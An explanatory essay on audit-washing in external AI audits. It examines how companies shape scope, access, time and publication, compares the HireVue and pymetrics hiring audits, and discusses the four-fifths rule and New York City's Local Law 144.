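# Audit-washing and company control over external audits: hiring algorithms and frontier AI models

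## What can an audited company control, and when does an audit become audit-washing?

An external audit of an AI system is an examination by people who are not employees of the company behind it. Outsiders do this work because the people a system affects usually can't check it themselves. A job applicant whom screening software turns down sees only a rejection email, and a member of the public can't find out whether a new language model could help somebody make a pathogen. In hiring, the usual word for this kind of examination is "audit". For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, people mostly say "evaluation", or "pre-deployment evaluation" when the testing happens before public release.

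The company under examination is the auditee. The auditor may be a consultancy, a university group, a non-profit or a government institute. Customers, applicants, regulators and journalists read the result or hear about it. An established audit industry, such as financial accounting, has many more institutions around it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a paper by people who carried out bias audits under New York City's hiring law, lists standard-setting bodies, certification bodies and enforcement agencies among those that good external audits need. It concedes that audits in a young industry can fall short even when they copy the practices of an older one. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the field, opens with the remark that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". It recommends, among other things,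 a legal duty to disclose the key parts of audit findings and a formal way to evaluate, perhaps accredit, auditors.

A commissioned audit usually begins with a contract in which the company and the auditor agree on the questions, what the company will hand over, the deadline and who reads the draft. The auditor runs tests and sends its written findings to the company, which may correct errors. The company may then publish the whole report, a summary or a few sentences in a press release, and a law may require it to publish certain figures. A model developer often includes a paragraph or two about outside testing in the system card, a document it publishes alongside a new model. Sometimes the auditor publishes separately. Most people see only the shortest version, which the company has often written itself.

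### Scope, access, time and publication

An audited company may control four things: what the auditor examines, what the auditor can see, how long the auditor has, and what others can read. It often also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives it more influence. Companies have legitimate reasons for wanting some control over each of the four, and a restriction doesn't prove bad faith. But a restriction on any of them can also make a report misleading even if every sentence in it is true. The examples that follow are invented.

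Scope is the set of products, questions, time periods and harms that the audit may examine. It has to be limited because nobody can test everything a company sells for every possible fault, and a narrow question is more likely to have a definite answer. But a limited scope can also mislead. A vendor might sell one product that ranks résumés and another, used by nearly all its customers, that scores video interviews. It could hire an auditor to check only the résumé ranker for differences between men and women. If the auditor found none and wrote a careful report titled "Audit of the Company's Hiring Technology", the title could lead readers to think the audit had covered the video product too.

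Access is what the auditor may see or use. With black-box access, the auditor can feed inputs to the system and look at the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also look at the internals, meaning the code or, for a neural network, the learned numerical weights and the activity inside the model as it runs. Under either arrangement, the auditor may or may not also get training data, internal documents and conversations with staff. Companies restrict access to protect trade secrets and applicants' personal data, and because a developer can't get leaked model weights back. But suppose a vendor gives its auditor a spreadsheet with the score and sex of every applicant the software scored, and the auditor correctly finds that men and women got similar scores. The spreadsheet leaves out everyone an earlier filter rejected for a two-year gap in employment, most of them women who had been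 raising children.

The harm from too little testing time is harder to see, because a short test for a dangerous ability tends to produce a reassuring result. Suppose a developer gives outside testers a new model nine days before its release. They use a simple set-up to check whether it can break into a computer network, and it fails every time. They report that they observed no such ability. With another month, they would have built tools that let the model run programs, read the error messages and try again, and it would have succeeded. But developers can find it hard to give testers more time. The finished version may exist only shortly before launch, test results from an earlier version may not apply to it, and each week of delay costs money.

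Publication terms are the agreed rules on who reviews, redacts, delays or approves the auditor's report. A company has good grounds to redact personal data, unfixed security holes and instructions that would help someone do harm, and to correct factual errors. A right to approve the whole report is much stronger than any of these. A company with that right could commission three audits of the same product, get one good result and two bad ones, and publish only the good one, and readers would find no error in the published report.

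Of the four, publication terms probably matter most, because the other restrictions do more harm when the company can keep them secret. A reader who knows that a test lasted only nine days can give its results less weight, and a buyer who knows that the auditor never looked at the video product can ask why.

### Audit-washing and fairwashing

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a policy paper for the German Marshall Fund, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance that a system complies with laws and norms. Audit-washing is using an inadequate audit to claim assurance that the audit does not provide. The term follows "greenwashing," in which a company takes credit for environmental work it has not done.

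Goodman and Trehu proposed judging an audit by four questions.

- **Who** conducts it? A company's own staff, an independent firm and a government agency have different claims to be believed, and much depends on their competence, their independence and the data they can get.
- **What** do they examine? An algorithm sits inside an organization, with staff who act on its output and a business model that rewards some uses of it. An auditor can look at the code alone or at all of this, and can look before launch or after.
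- **Why** are they doing it? Checking compliance with a narrow legal rule is a different job from asking whether a system is fair in some broader sense.
- **How** do they do it? Without common methods and standards, a reader can't compare one audit with another or tell a thorough one from a thin one.

An auditee that controls scope largely settles the "what" and the "why", and limits on access and time constrain the "how".

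Fairwashing differs from audit-washing, though people sometimes confuse the two. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, defined it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". They meant a specific practice, in which a company that fears an audit builds a second, simpler model that closely imitates the real one but treats groups more evenly, then shows it to the auditor as an explanation of how the real system decides. Researchers have since applied the word to false evidence more generally. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, describe a platform that runs the interface through which the auditor must send test queries. The platform can answer those queries with a fair model and use a discriminatory one for everyone else.

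If an honest auditor tests the résumé ranker of the vendor with two products, and the vendor advertises the result to buyers of its video scorer, that is audit-washing, even though nobody lied to the auditor. If a competent auditor sets out to test the video scorer, and the vendor secretly routes the test videos to a cleaned-up copy, that is fairwashing, and it deceives the auditor first. Publishing what the auditor examined helps a lot against audit-washing but does nothing against fairwashing. To catch fairwashing, the auditor needs some independent way to check the evidence, and researchers have run experiments on how well auditors can do that.

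Audit-washing therefore doesn't need a dishonest or careless auditor. An auditor who answers the question in the contract accurately and with proper caveats has done the job, but has no say over the company's press release. Sometimes the weakness is in the standard the auditor follows. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of software that crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. It argues that a loosely drawn standard can lend credibility to audits that arguably comply with it but don't achieve what its drafters wanted. The paper cites New York City's hiring audits as another case where an audit might satisfy the rules but assess bias incompletely.

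An outsider can test for audit-washing by comparing what the auditor examined (which product and version, which groups of people, which harms, with what access, and for how long) with what the company told the public. If the company's claim goes further than the examination, the excess is audit-washing. The claim "An independent audit found our hiring software free of bias" would require somebody to have examined all the software, in the form customers use, for every common kind of bias. "An independent auditor compared the scores our résumé ranker gave to men and women last year and found no large difference" requires only that comparison. A company could make either claim about the same audit, but only the first would be audit-washing. Critics made this kind of complaint about the audit commissioned by the video-interview company HireVue.

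The test is hard to apply when a company says only "independently audited", which is true, and lets readers assume the rest. It seems fair to judge the phrase by what an ordinary buyer or applicant would take it to mean, but people will disagree about what that is. The test is also hard to apply when a company keeps the scope secret, because an outsider then has nothing to put in the first column. Secrecy alone doesn't establish audit-washing, but it does mean that outsiders have no reason yet to trust the claim. The test ignores motive, because an executive who sincerely misreads a narrow report as general approval gives the public the same false assurance as one who knows better. But the label sounds like an accusation of fraud, and a company that expects to hear it after any limited audit may decide to have no audit at all. That is a reason to apply the label to misleading claims and not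 to limited audits that companies describe accurately.

### What the auditor measures

Auditors of hiring tools at least have a common measure, the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer or its software selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The following example uses an invented employer whose software decides who gets an interview.

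| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 240 | 30% | 0.75 |

The women's ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75, which is below the threshold in the US four-fifths rule. The EEOC (1978), the federal agency that enforces employment-discrimination law, issued the rule with other agencies in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal enforcers generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". An employer can still defend the procedure by validating it, which means showing by accepted methods that it bears on job performance.

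The guidelines allow exceptions to the rule in both directions. If ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get through, the ratio is again 0.75, but one more woman would bring it to 1.00, so the figure means very little. If 20,000 men and 20,000 women apply, and 40% of the men and 36% of the women get through, the ratio is 0.90, which passes comfortably. But 800 fewer women than men got through, and chance could hardly explain a gap that size. The guidelines say a smaller difference like this can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

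An audit's scope can change even this simple ratio. Suppose women's ratio is 0.90 at the software stage and 0.85 at the interviews that follow. Each stage passes the four-fifths test, but the ratio for the whole process is the product of the two, 0.765, which fails. Federal agencies look first at the total process, so an employer's software can pass an audit even though its hiring as a whole would fail. The rule also covers only race, sex and ethnic group. The guidelines expressly leave age and disability to other laws, so an auditor who calculates only the usual ratios will learn nothing about age or disability discrimination.

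The rule's official standing is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal statute against job discrimination. OPM, the government's personnel office, then removed them from its own hiring regulations, objecting that liability for unequal outcomes encourages employers to take race into account. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the EEOC had not yet issued the rule when that report appeared. The EEOC said its plan would not affect other agencies' use of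 the guidelines. Auditors can still calculate the ratio even if the 80% threshold is dropped.

Methods for evaluating frontier models are less settled. Evaluators test what a model can do, such as help with a biological weapon, exploit software flaws or work for hours without supervision. They also test how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users, and how easily people can get around its safeguards. Many of the harms haven't happened, so evaluators can't count past outcomes, as hiring auditors can with records of past applicants. They have to build tasks that stand in for the harm, and different teams build different tasks. Scores also depend heavily on test conditions. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one gave it better tools or a hundred more attempts.

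## Who set the scope of the HireVue and pymetrics audits, and what did they leave out?

In 2020 two companies that sell hiring software let outsiders audit it. HireVue, whose software records and scores video interviews, hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Pymetrics, a start-up that screens job applicants with computer games, paid for an audit by computer scientists at Northeastern University led by Christo Wilson. Both audits were favorable, but critics complained that they had skipped important questions. Wilson's team published its contract with pymetrics, so it's fairly easy to find out who decided what in that audit. For HireVue, outsiders have to rely on an eight-page report and the accounts of people who disagree about it.

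### The HireVue audit

HireVue had reason to want an outside opinion after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. According to EPIC (2021), the complaint called HireVue's tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias, and accused the company of deceptively denying that it used facial recognition.

ORCAA did its work in April and May 2020 and dated its report December 15. The report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), covers one use of one product, the pre-built assessments that employers give to people starting their careers, including students they recruit on campus. Applicants answer interview questions on a webcam and play psychometric games. Algorithms turn both into scores for eight competencies, such as communication, adaptability and cognitive ability, and the scores determine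 how applicants rank. The top group goes on to an in-person interview, the employer rejects the bottom group, and a human reviewer looks at everyone in between.

It is unclear who narrowed the audit to a single use case, because the accounts conflict. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" use case, because hard cases teach more, which suggests that HireVue made the choice on ORCAA's advice. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that HireVue had been open to any type of audit, including one of its whole process, and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case to keep the discussion concrete. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, wrote in a Fast Company article, which Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, that the report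 made it clear ORCAA had proposed more holistic examinations. However, the report's eight pages don't mention such a proposal. O'Neil didn't comment to either publication.

ORCAA described its method as an extended conversation. It read background documents from HireVue, then asked people with a stake in the software how it could fail and what that would mean for them. It spoke to HireVue's data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff, to one customer and to an AI-fairness researcher. It also spoke to Integrate Advisors, which represented neuro-atypical candidates, and to Jopwell and re:work, which represented minority candidates. ORCAA put their concerns into a grid and went through it with HireVue to identify the ones that could ruin the product. Then it met HireVue's specialists, read the company's documentation on how it builds and tests its models, and listed tasks for each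 priority concern.

ORCAA didn't examine HireVue's code or training data. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue hadn't limited the auditors' access, and that ORCAA's approach focused on how the software affects people. That may well be true. Asking affected people is a sensible way to find problems that nobody inside a company has thought of, but it can't confirm that the software does what the documents describe.

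The conversations led to a finding about the videos that HireVue's software sets aside for a human to score. It sets aside about 5% of videos, for example because the candidate is inaudible or the clip is very short. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap in the rate of human review. ORCAA didn't report what scores those answers then received, so the published evidence doesn't show whether HireVue replaced an uneven rate of human review with an uneven rate of low scores.

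ORCAA's audit left several other concerns for later work. HireVue had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers, but ORCAA didn't report the result, and HireVue hadn't yet looked at regional accents. HireVue's past data suggested that some groups abandon an assessment midway more often than others, so the company planned a survey. It had also made the scores less sensitive to arbitrary word choices, such as "soda" or "pop", and was giving candidates clearer instructions and more practice.

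ORCAA's main finding was that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It added that HireVue ensures every assessment meets the main legal standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age. As support, it described HireVue's own testing. HireVue calculates an impact ratio, and takes 0.8 or more as showing no practically significant adverse impact if the sample has at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. It also tests for statistical significance, and won't release an assessment that fails both tests. These rules are reasonable, but ORCAA published no impact ratio for any actual assessment, and the only one in its report, 0.93, is a made-up example. ORCAA also reported that the models accurately predict the scores trained human reviewers would have given, but it gave no figure for their accuracy.

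ORCAA disclosed most of the audit's limits in its report. It wrote that this was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's algorithms. The audit left out custom assessments, which HireVue builds around a customer's own measures of success, such as sales or length of service. ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about which fixes the company had made. It also noted that HireVue often had no data on candidates' religion or disability.

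### Was facial analysis in scope?

ORCAA discussed facial analysis but reported no test of it. Some HireVue models had counted a candidate's facial movements toward the score. The people ORCAA interviewed worried that this made candidates uncomfortable, and that the software would send people with head or face coverings to human review more often than others. According to ORCAA, HireVue had begun to phase the feature out before the audit and was removing it from existing models at their annual reviews. Some older models therefore still used it during the audit, so a test would have been useful.

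It is hard to determine how much facial analysis mattered. A HireVue executive said in 2019 that it could account for 10% to 30% of a competency score, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. In Kahn's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), Zuloaga said that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% to a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Both could be right, because the executive was describing influence on the score and Zuloaga was describing predictive power. In that case, facial analysis could have changed a candidate's score considerably while barely improving the model's predictions. Readers can't tell from ORCAA's report whether that hurt some groups more than others.

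### HireVue's press release and its critics

HireVue released the report on January 12, 2021. In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the audit as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised". ORCAA's sentence begins "The assessments", meaning the pre-built ones it had looked at. Replacing "The" with "[HireVue]" makes the sentence seem to cover everything HireVue sells. In *Industry leadership*, a blog post published the same day, Zuloaga (2021) inserted the name without the brackets. The press release also identified the early-career use case but called it "representative", although ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

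In response, HireVue's Zuloaga told The Markup that the use case overlapped substantially with the assessments most HireVue candidates go through, so she may have been thinking of candidates while ORCAA was thinking of the whole business. The company also pointed out that its release specified the scenario and that the report was publicly available.

VentureBeat found, though, that readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could see the report. Engler wrote that he had to promise not to share it in any way, so he couldn't quote the passages he was writing about. ORCAA didn't offer its own copy, and Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, sent readers to HireVue to download it. It's hard to see what the agreement protected, since HireVue gave the report to anyone who accepted the terms and it contained no code or candidates' data. The agreement probably led more people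 to rely on the press release.

This was audit-washing, because the altered quotation and the word "representative" both overstated the audit. It was a fairly mild case, since the release named the use case and linked to a report that included the caveats, and some readers evidently found them. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, written for human-resources staff, repeated the word "representative" but also said that the audit wasn't comprehensive.

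Engler judged HireVue more harshly, accusing it of using a partial quotation and misleading phrasing to suggest that the audit had cleared all its assessments. He thought it wanted good press more than it wanted to examine itself. He put much of the blame on incentives. An accounting firm suffers when a client it approved turns out to be a fraud, but an algorithm auditor has little to fear, because the harm falls on individuals and is hard to diagnose. The company being audited also pays the auditor, and every audit involves judgment calls that can favor the client. Companies may even be better off not examining their algorithms. Engler wrote that people remember that Amazon built a sexist hiring algorithm but may forget that it found the problem itself and scrapped the project.

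Other auditors objected too. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, praised ORCAA's analysis but told The Markup that HireVue was undermining the whole field by turning the analysis into "marketing collateral". Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, which had launched a certification course for AI auditors, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that without common standards, the HireVue and pymetrics reports were "a consulting gig" rather than audits.

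HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that the company hadn't mischaracterized the results and that he was proud of them. He agreed that a standard definition of an algorithmic audit would help. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, linked the complaints about the release to the lack of legal requirements and suggested that companies should have to disclose audits the way listed companies disclose their accounts.

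There is a case for giving HireVue more credit. Kahn thought the company seemed sincere and had set an example for other businesses, though he allowed that damage control might have been part of its motive. He also said that human hiring can be unfair too. Very few companies were doing even this much. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem the company couldn't fix, leaving it without plausible deniability.

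### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics builds a separate model for each employer. Usually 50 to 100 of the employer's best current staff play twelve games based on psychological experiments, and pymetrics trains the model to distinguish their play from that of a general comparison group. Applicants then play the same games, and the model sorts them into "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended", typically with cut-offs at the 70th and 50th percentiles. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on more than 10,000 earlier players who chose to report their race and gender. The company said it never released a model whose lowest impact ratio fell below 0.8.

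Wilson's team began checking that claim in the summer of 2020. The four Northeastern researchers wrote the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), on their own. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), a March 2021 conference paper, had eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. According to a note in the paper, the employees contributed to the background, design and discussion but didn't materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

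Before starting the pymetrics audit, the researchers agreed to accept the four-fifths rule as the definition of fairness, the impact ratio as the measure, and the official categories of race and gender. They also agreed not to question pymetrics' practice of testing models after training, and not to test combined groups such as Asian women. Wilson and colleagues wrote that pymetrics was interested in such groups but saw a risk that passing over a more accurate model to protect a group regulators didn't recognize might give someone grounds for a legal dispute.

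The team got internal documents, the source code and eight of the working files in which pymetrics' data scientists build models. One file was a blank template, six came from recent jobs for clients, and one came with the full data for a completed job. Pymetrics itself chose five of the six client files, at random. The researchers worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics supplied, which didn't have enough memory for larger versions of some of their tests. At the end they watched a pymetrics data scientist build and release a model, to check that the process matched the files. They still had to assume that what pymetrics showed them was genuine.

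Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics paid the university a grant of $104,465 in three installments. The researchers reported that the university had received all of the money before they delivered their findings. They had considered working for free but decided against it, arguing that if people trusted only unpaid audits, few could afford to be auditors and graduate students would be doing skilled work for nothing. Wilson also had to sign an agreement not to take a job with a competitor.

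Pymetrics had 30 days to review anything the team wanted to publish. It could have proprietary information removed, and it could start fixing any problem and have the report describe the fix. It could not edit the text or otherwise limit its circulation. *Algorithm Audits*, a web page about Wilson's work with companies, has the contract, the non-compete agreement, the budget and the final report, with one section on model training redacted at pymetrics' request. The contract also limited advertising. Pymetrics could state that the relationship existed and what it was for, and could use the university's name in a first press release about this, but it needed written approval for other publicity that used the name. Terms like these would have made it harder for HireVue to publish its altered quotation.

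The researchers didn't want pymetrics to know how they would test it. They reported that the company knew only which product they would audit and that they might use synthetic data. But the work plan attached to the Northeastern University contract also describes feeding the system training samples made up of, for example, 100% or 90% white men, which became one of the main tests. The secrecy was therefore only partial, though the plan doesn't show that pymetrics prepared for the test.

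The team asked five questions:

- **Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?** The researchers read it and found that it does, for two genders and five racial and ethnic groups.
- **Do the models use race or gender as an input?** They don't. Pymetrics uses that information only for testing.
- **Can a dishonest employer trick the system into approving a biased model?** The team tried, with invented staff data that over-represented groups such as white men. Each time, either the system failed to produce a model or the model it produced passed the test.
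- **Can an employee release a biased model by mistake or on purpose?** Nothing in the software prevents a data scientist from uploading an untested model. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the team considered reasonable protection.
- **Does the preparation of the data hide bias?** When a player skips part of a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than others, and this method was the least accurate of the seven the team tried. But when the researchers retested pymetrics' model on data filled in by better methods, it still satisfied the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

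The two publications differ slightly on the last question. The team also trained new models on the better data, and Wilson and colleagues called one of these the fairest overall in their own report. It found 68% of strong performers, compared with 75% for the original. Another new model was about as fair as the original and found 77%. In the paper they wrote with pymetrics, Wilson and colleagues said only that they couldn't find a model that outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance, and they omitted the results for brevity. The differences are small, the researchers warned that they might not hold for other data, and their statement may mean that no model beat the original on both measures. Still, someone who read only the joint paper wouldn't learn about the fairer model, so the auditors' right to publish their own report was useful here.

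### What passing the four-fifths rule leaves open

The pymetrics audit is good evidence that the company's standard process did what the company said. It shows that the code compared pass rates correctly and that biased staff data was unlikely to go undetected. It doesn't show that the games help an employer choose good workers. Picking applicants by lottery would easily pass the four-fifths test in a large enough pool, but it wouldn't identify good workers.

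Wilson's team didn't examine whether the games measure real abilities or whether those abilities matter at work. They wrote that, as computer scientists, they weren't capable of judging this. Pymetrics gave them a confidential presentation of its own validation results, and they urged the company to publish it. They also pointed out that job seekers may care more about differential validity, meaning whether scores predict performance equally well for every group. A game might identify good workers accurately among white applicants but almost at random among Black applicants, and it would still satisfy the four-fifths rule if it passed equal shares of both groups.

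The test data may also have been unrepresentative. They came from past players who had agreed to state their race and gender, and who may differ from the people applying for a particular job. Pymetrics had studied this with data on about 40,000 applicants to four clients, and found that people of different groups were about equally willing to answer. The researchers found that somewhat reassuring. They took more comfort from the checks pymetrics runs on real applicants after a model is in use, which should catch a model that works unfairly in practice, but they hadn't audited those checks. They also made no claims about models customized for particular employers, for which pymetrics sometimes replaced the four-fifths rule with another standard. The audit didn't cover age or disability.

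### Should the company choose the questions?

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, objected to this kind of audit in general because auditors often examine only "a narrow range of concerns set in advance" by the developer, usually bias across legally protected groups. They cited the pymetrics audit as an example. They argued that auditors should also examine the assumptions behind a tool and where those assumptions come from. Pymetrics assumes that the way people play games predicts their success at work, an assumption they traced to the eugenic belief that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it. An audit that checks only whether such a tool works as intended may lend support to a bad idea.

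They are right about who set the terms, as Wilson's team openly acknowledged. But the history of an idea doesn't settle whether a particular game predicts performance. Someone would need to compare scores with how people later did at work. By the researchers' account, they left validity out of the audit because they lacked the expertise to assess it, not because pymetrics kept it out. Sloane and her co-authors suggest filling that gap by putting psychologists and other social scientists on audit teams.

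Wilson and colleagues defended what they called a cooperative audit, in which independent experts get inside access while the company keeps its trade secrets and its applicants' data private. A company's own employees can see everything but aren't independent, and outsiders who test a product without permission can't read the code. Wilson and colleagues hoped that a fair and practical procedure would persuade more companies to volunteer. They also argued that auditors should insist that the company state its criteria beforehand, because otherwise the auditors have nothing definite to check. They credited much of their own success to pymetrics having done so.

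That is a good argument for making a company state its standard, but a weaker one for promising not to question that standard. The team could have checked pymetrics' claim about the four-fifths rule and also published the impact ratio for Asian women, using data it already had. Pymetrics might have refused those terms because of its legal worries, and then the team couldn't have reviewed the code either. Wilson's team accepted the narrower audit and published a full list of what it excluded, which seems defensible for a first attempt.

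### The two audits compared

| Decision | HireVue and ORCAA | pymetrics and Northeastern |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of product | Apparently HireVue, on ORCAA's advice; accounts differ | Both parties, in a published contract |
| Questions | Raised by people with a stake in the software | Five, within limits agreed beforehand |
| Access | Documents and interviews | Documents, source code and one client's full data |
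| Auditor's own tests | No test results published | Code review, attempts to trick the system, retests on different data |
| Payment | Fee not disclosed | $104,465, as a grant to the university |
| Right to publish | Terms not disclosed; HireVue distributed the report | Auditors could publish after a 30-day review |
| Fixes | ORCAA accepted HireVue's word | Pymetrics could have its fixes described in the report |

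ORCAA let people raise whatever worried them, so its audit covered problems such as accents, unclear instructions and candidates who give up, which Wilson's team did not examine. But ORCAA published almost nothing that would let a reader check HireVue's account. Wilson's team checked a great deal for itself, but on questions where pymetrics could expect to do well, because the company had built its whole process around the four-fifths rule. An applicant would want both open-ended questions and independent checks. Neither audit covered whether people who score well go on to do the job well.

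### Later audits

HireVue returned to the question of job relevance in April 2021, when it announced the results of an audit by Landers Workforce Science, the firm of Professor Richard Landers (HireVue, 2021). Landers examined HireVue's use of industrial-organizational psychology by interviewing its science team and reviewing nearly 1,000 pages of documents. He concluded that the company generally met or exceeded industry standards, and he found no weakness that critically undermined its approach. He particularly praised how HireVue identifies the competencies a job requires. This is evidence that the assessments cover relevant topics, but the announcement contains no figures on whether high scorers perform better. HireVue said the full report was available to read.

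*Algorithm Audits* lists only the 2020 audit of pymetrics, but that page covers only the work of Wilson's group, so another auditor may have examined the company since. HireVue hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, in January 2023 for an external bias audit of its algorithms, this time for a legal reason. In its announcement, carried by HrTech Cube, HireVue presented the audit as a response to the requirements of New York City's law.

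## What has New York City's bias-audit law produced?

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144, the law that led HireVue to hire DCI, in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city, not the audited company, decides how bias is measured, which groups are compared and the minimum an employer must publish. But employers still decide whether the law applies to them, they or their software vendors choose the auditor, and they have a good deal of say over the data. Few audits have appeared, and it's hard to tell why.

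### Which tools count, and who decides?

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Software counts as an AEDT if it is based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, produces a simplified output such as a score, category or recommendation, and the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

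Most of the difficulty lies in that last phrase. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, gave it a fairly narrow meaning. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer's software qualifies only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
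- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

Suppose an employer bases 40% of its hiring decision on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample. The software is an AEDT because its score counts for more than any other factor. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and cuts the work sample to 20%, the law no longer applies, as long as the score never overrules the other factors. Applicants would see no difference. Few recruiters use exact percentages, so whether the law applies often depends on how an employer describes the way it makes hiring decisions.

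The law covers early screening as well as the final decision, but only for people who have applied for a specific position and employees being considered for promotion. The City of New York confirmed in June 2023 guidance that an employer needs no audit for software that searches a résumé bank or picks people to invite to apply.

Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and its decision usually stands. It doesn't have to register its software or ask DCWP for a ruling. Wright and colleagues described employers' discretion as near-total and found no formal way to challenge their decisions. One employer could need an audit while another using identical software does not.

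There are ordinary reasons for this arrangement. As Wright and colleagues acknowledged, regulators commonly let companies work out whether a rule applies to them, and an employer knows best how much weight it gives a score. A city can also regulate employers within its borders but not software developers elsewhere. The law therefore makes employers responsible for the audit, even though most of them lease their software and the vendors hold much of the information an auditor would want.

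### What the auditor calculates and the employer publishes

DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. Under its rules an auditor must be capable of impartial judgment and must never have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't be an employee of the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose and pay the auditor, so the incentive problem that Engler described after the HireVue audit remains.

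If a tool selects people or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. Wilson's team had agreed not to test combined groups at pymetrics, so the law requires more than that audit did in this respect. The law doesn't require any calculations for age or disability.

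For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) called the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But suppose the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 150 are men and 50 are women. At that cut-off, the ratio is 5% of women divided by 15% of men, or 0.33. The law doesn't require the auditor to calculate this second ratio.

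The employer must post the date of the audit, the date it began using the tool, an explanation of the data, and each group's number of applicants, rates and impact ratio. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. An auditor may skip the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still give the group's numbers. Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an AEDT on them, but needn't offer them another way to apply.

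An employer that uses an AEDT therefore can't lawfully keep a bad result to itself, as it could with a voluntary audit. But it only has to post the most recent audit. The rules DCWP adopted in 2023 don't appear to stop an employer that dislikes one result from commissioning a second audit and posting that instead. Gerchick and colleagues listed this kind of "opinion shopping" among the problems that future audit laws need to address.

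The law sets no passing score, and the city stated in its guidance that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results of a ...". DCWP gives a hypothetical audit of "culture fit" scores in which 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could post those results and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well be breaking federal, state or city bans on discrimination, which still apply. DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

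An employer that breaks the audit law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each failure to notify a candidate counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 for each of 365 days, but found it unclear whether the city would count violations by system, applicant or job posting.

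### How pooled data can hide one employer's results

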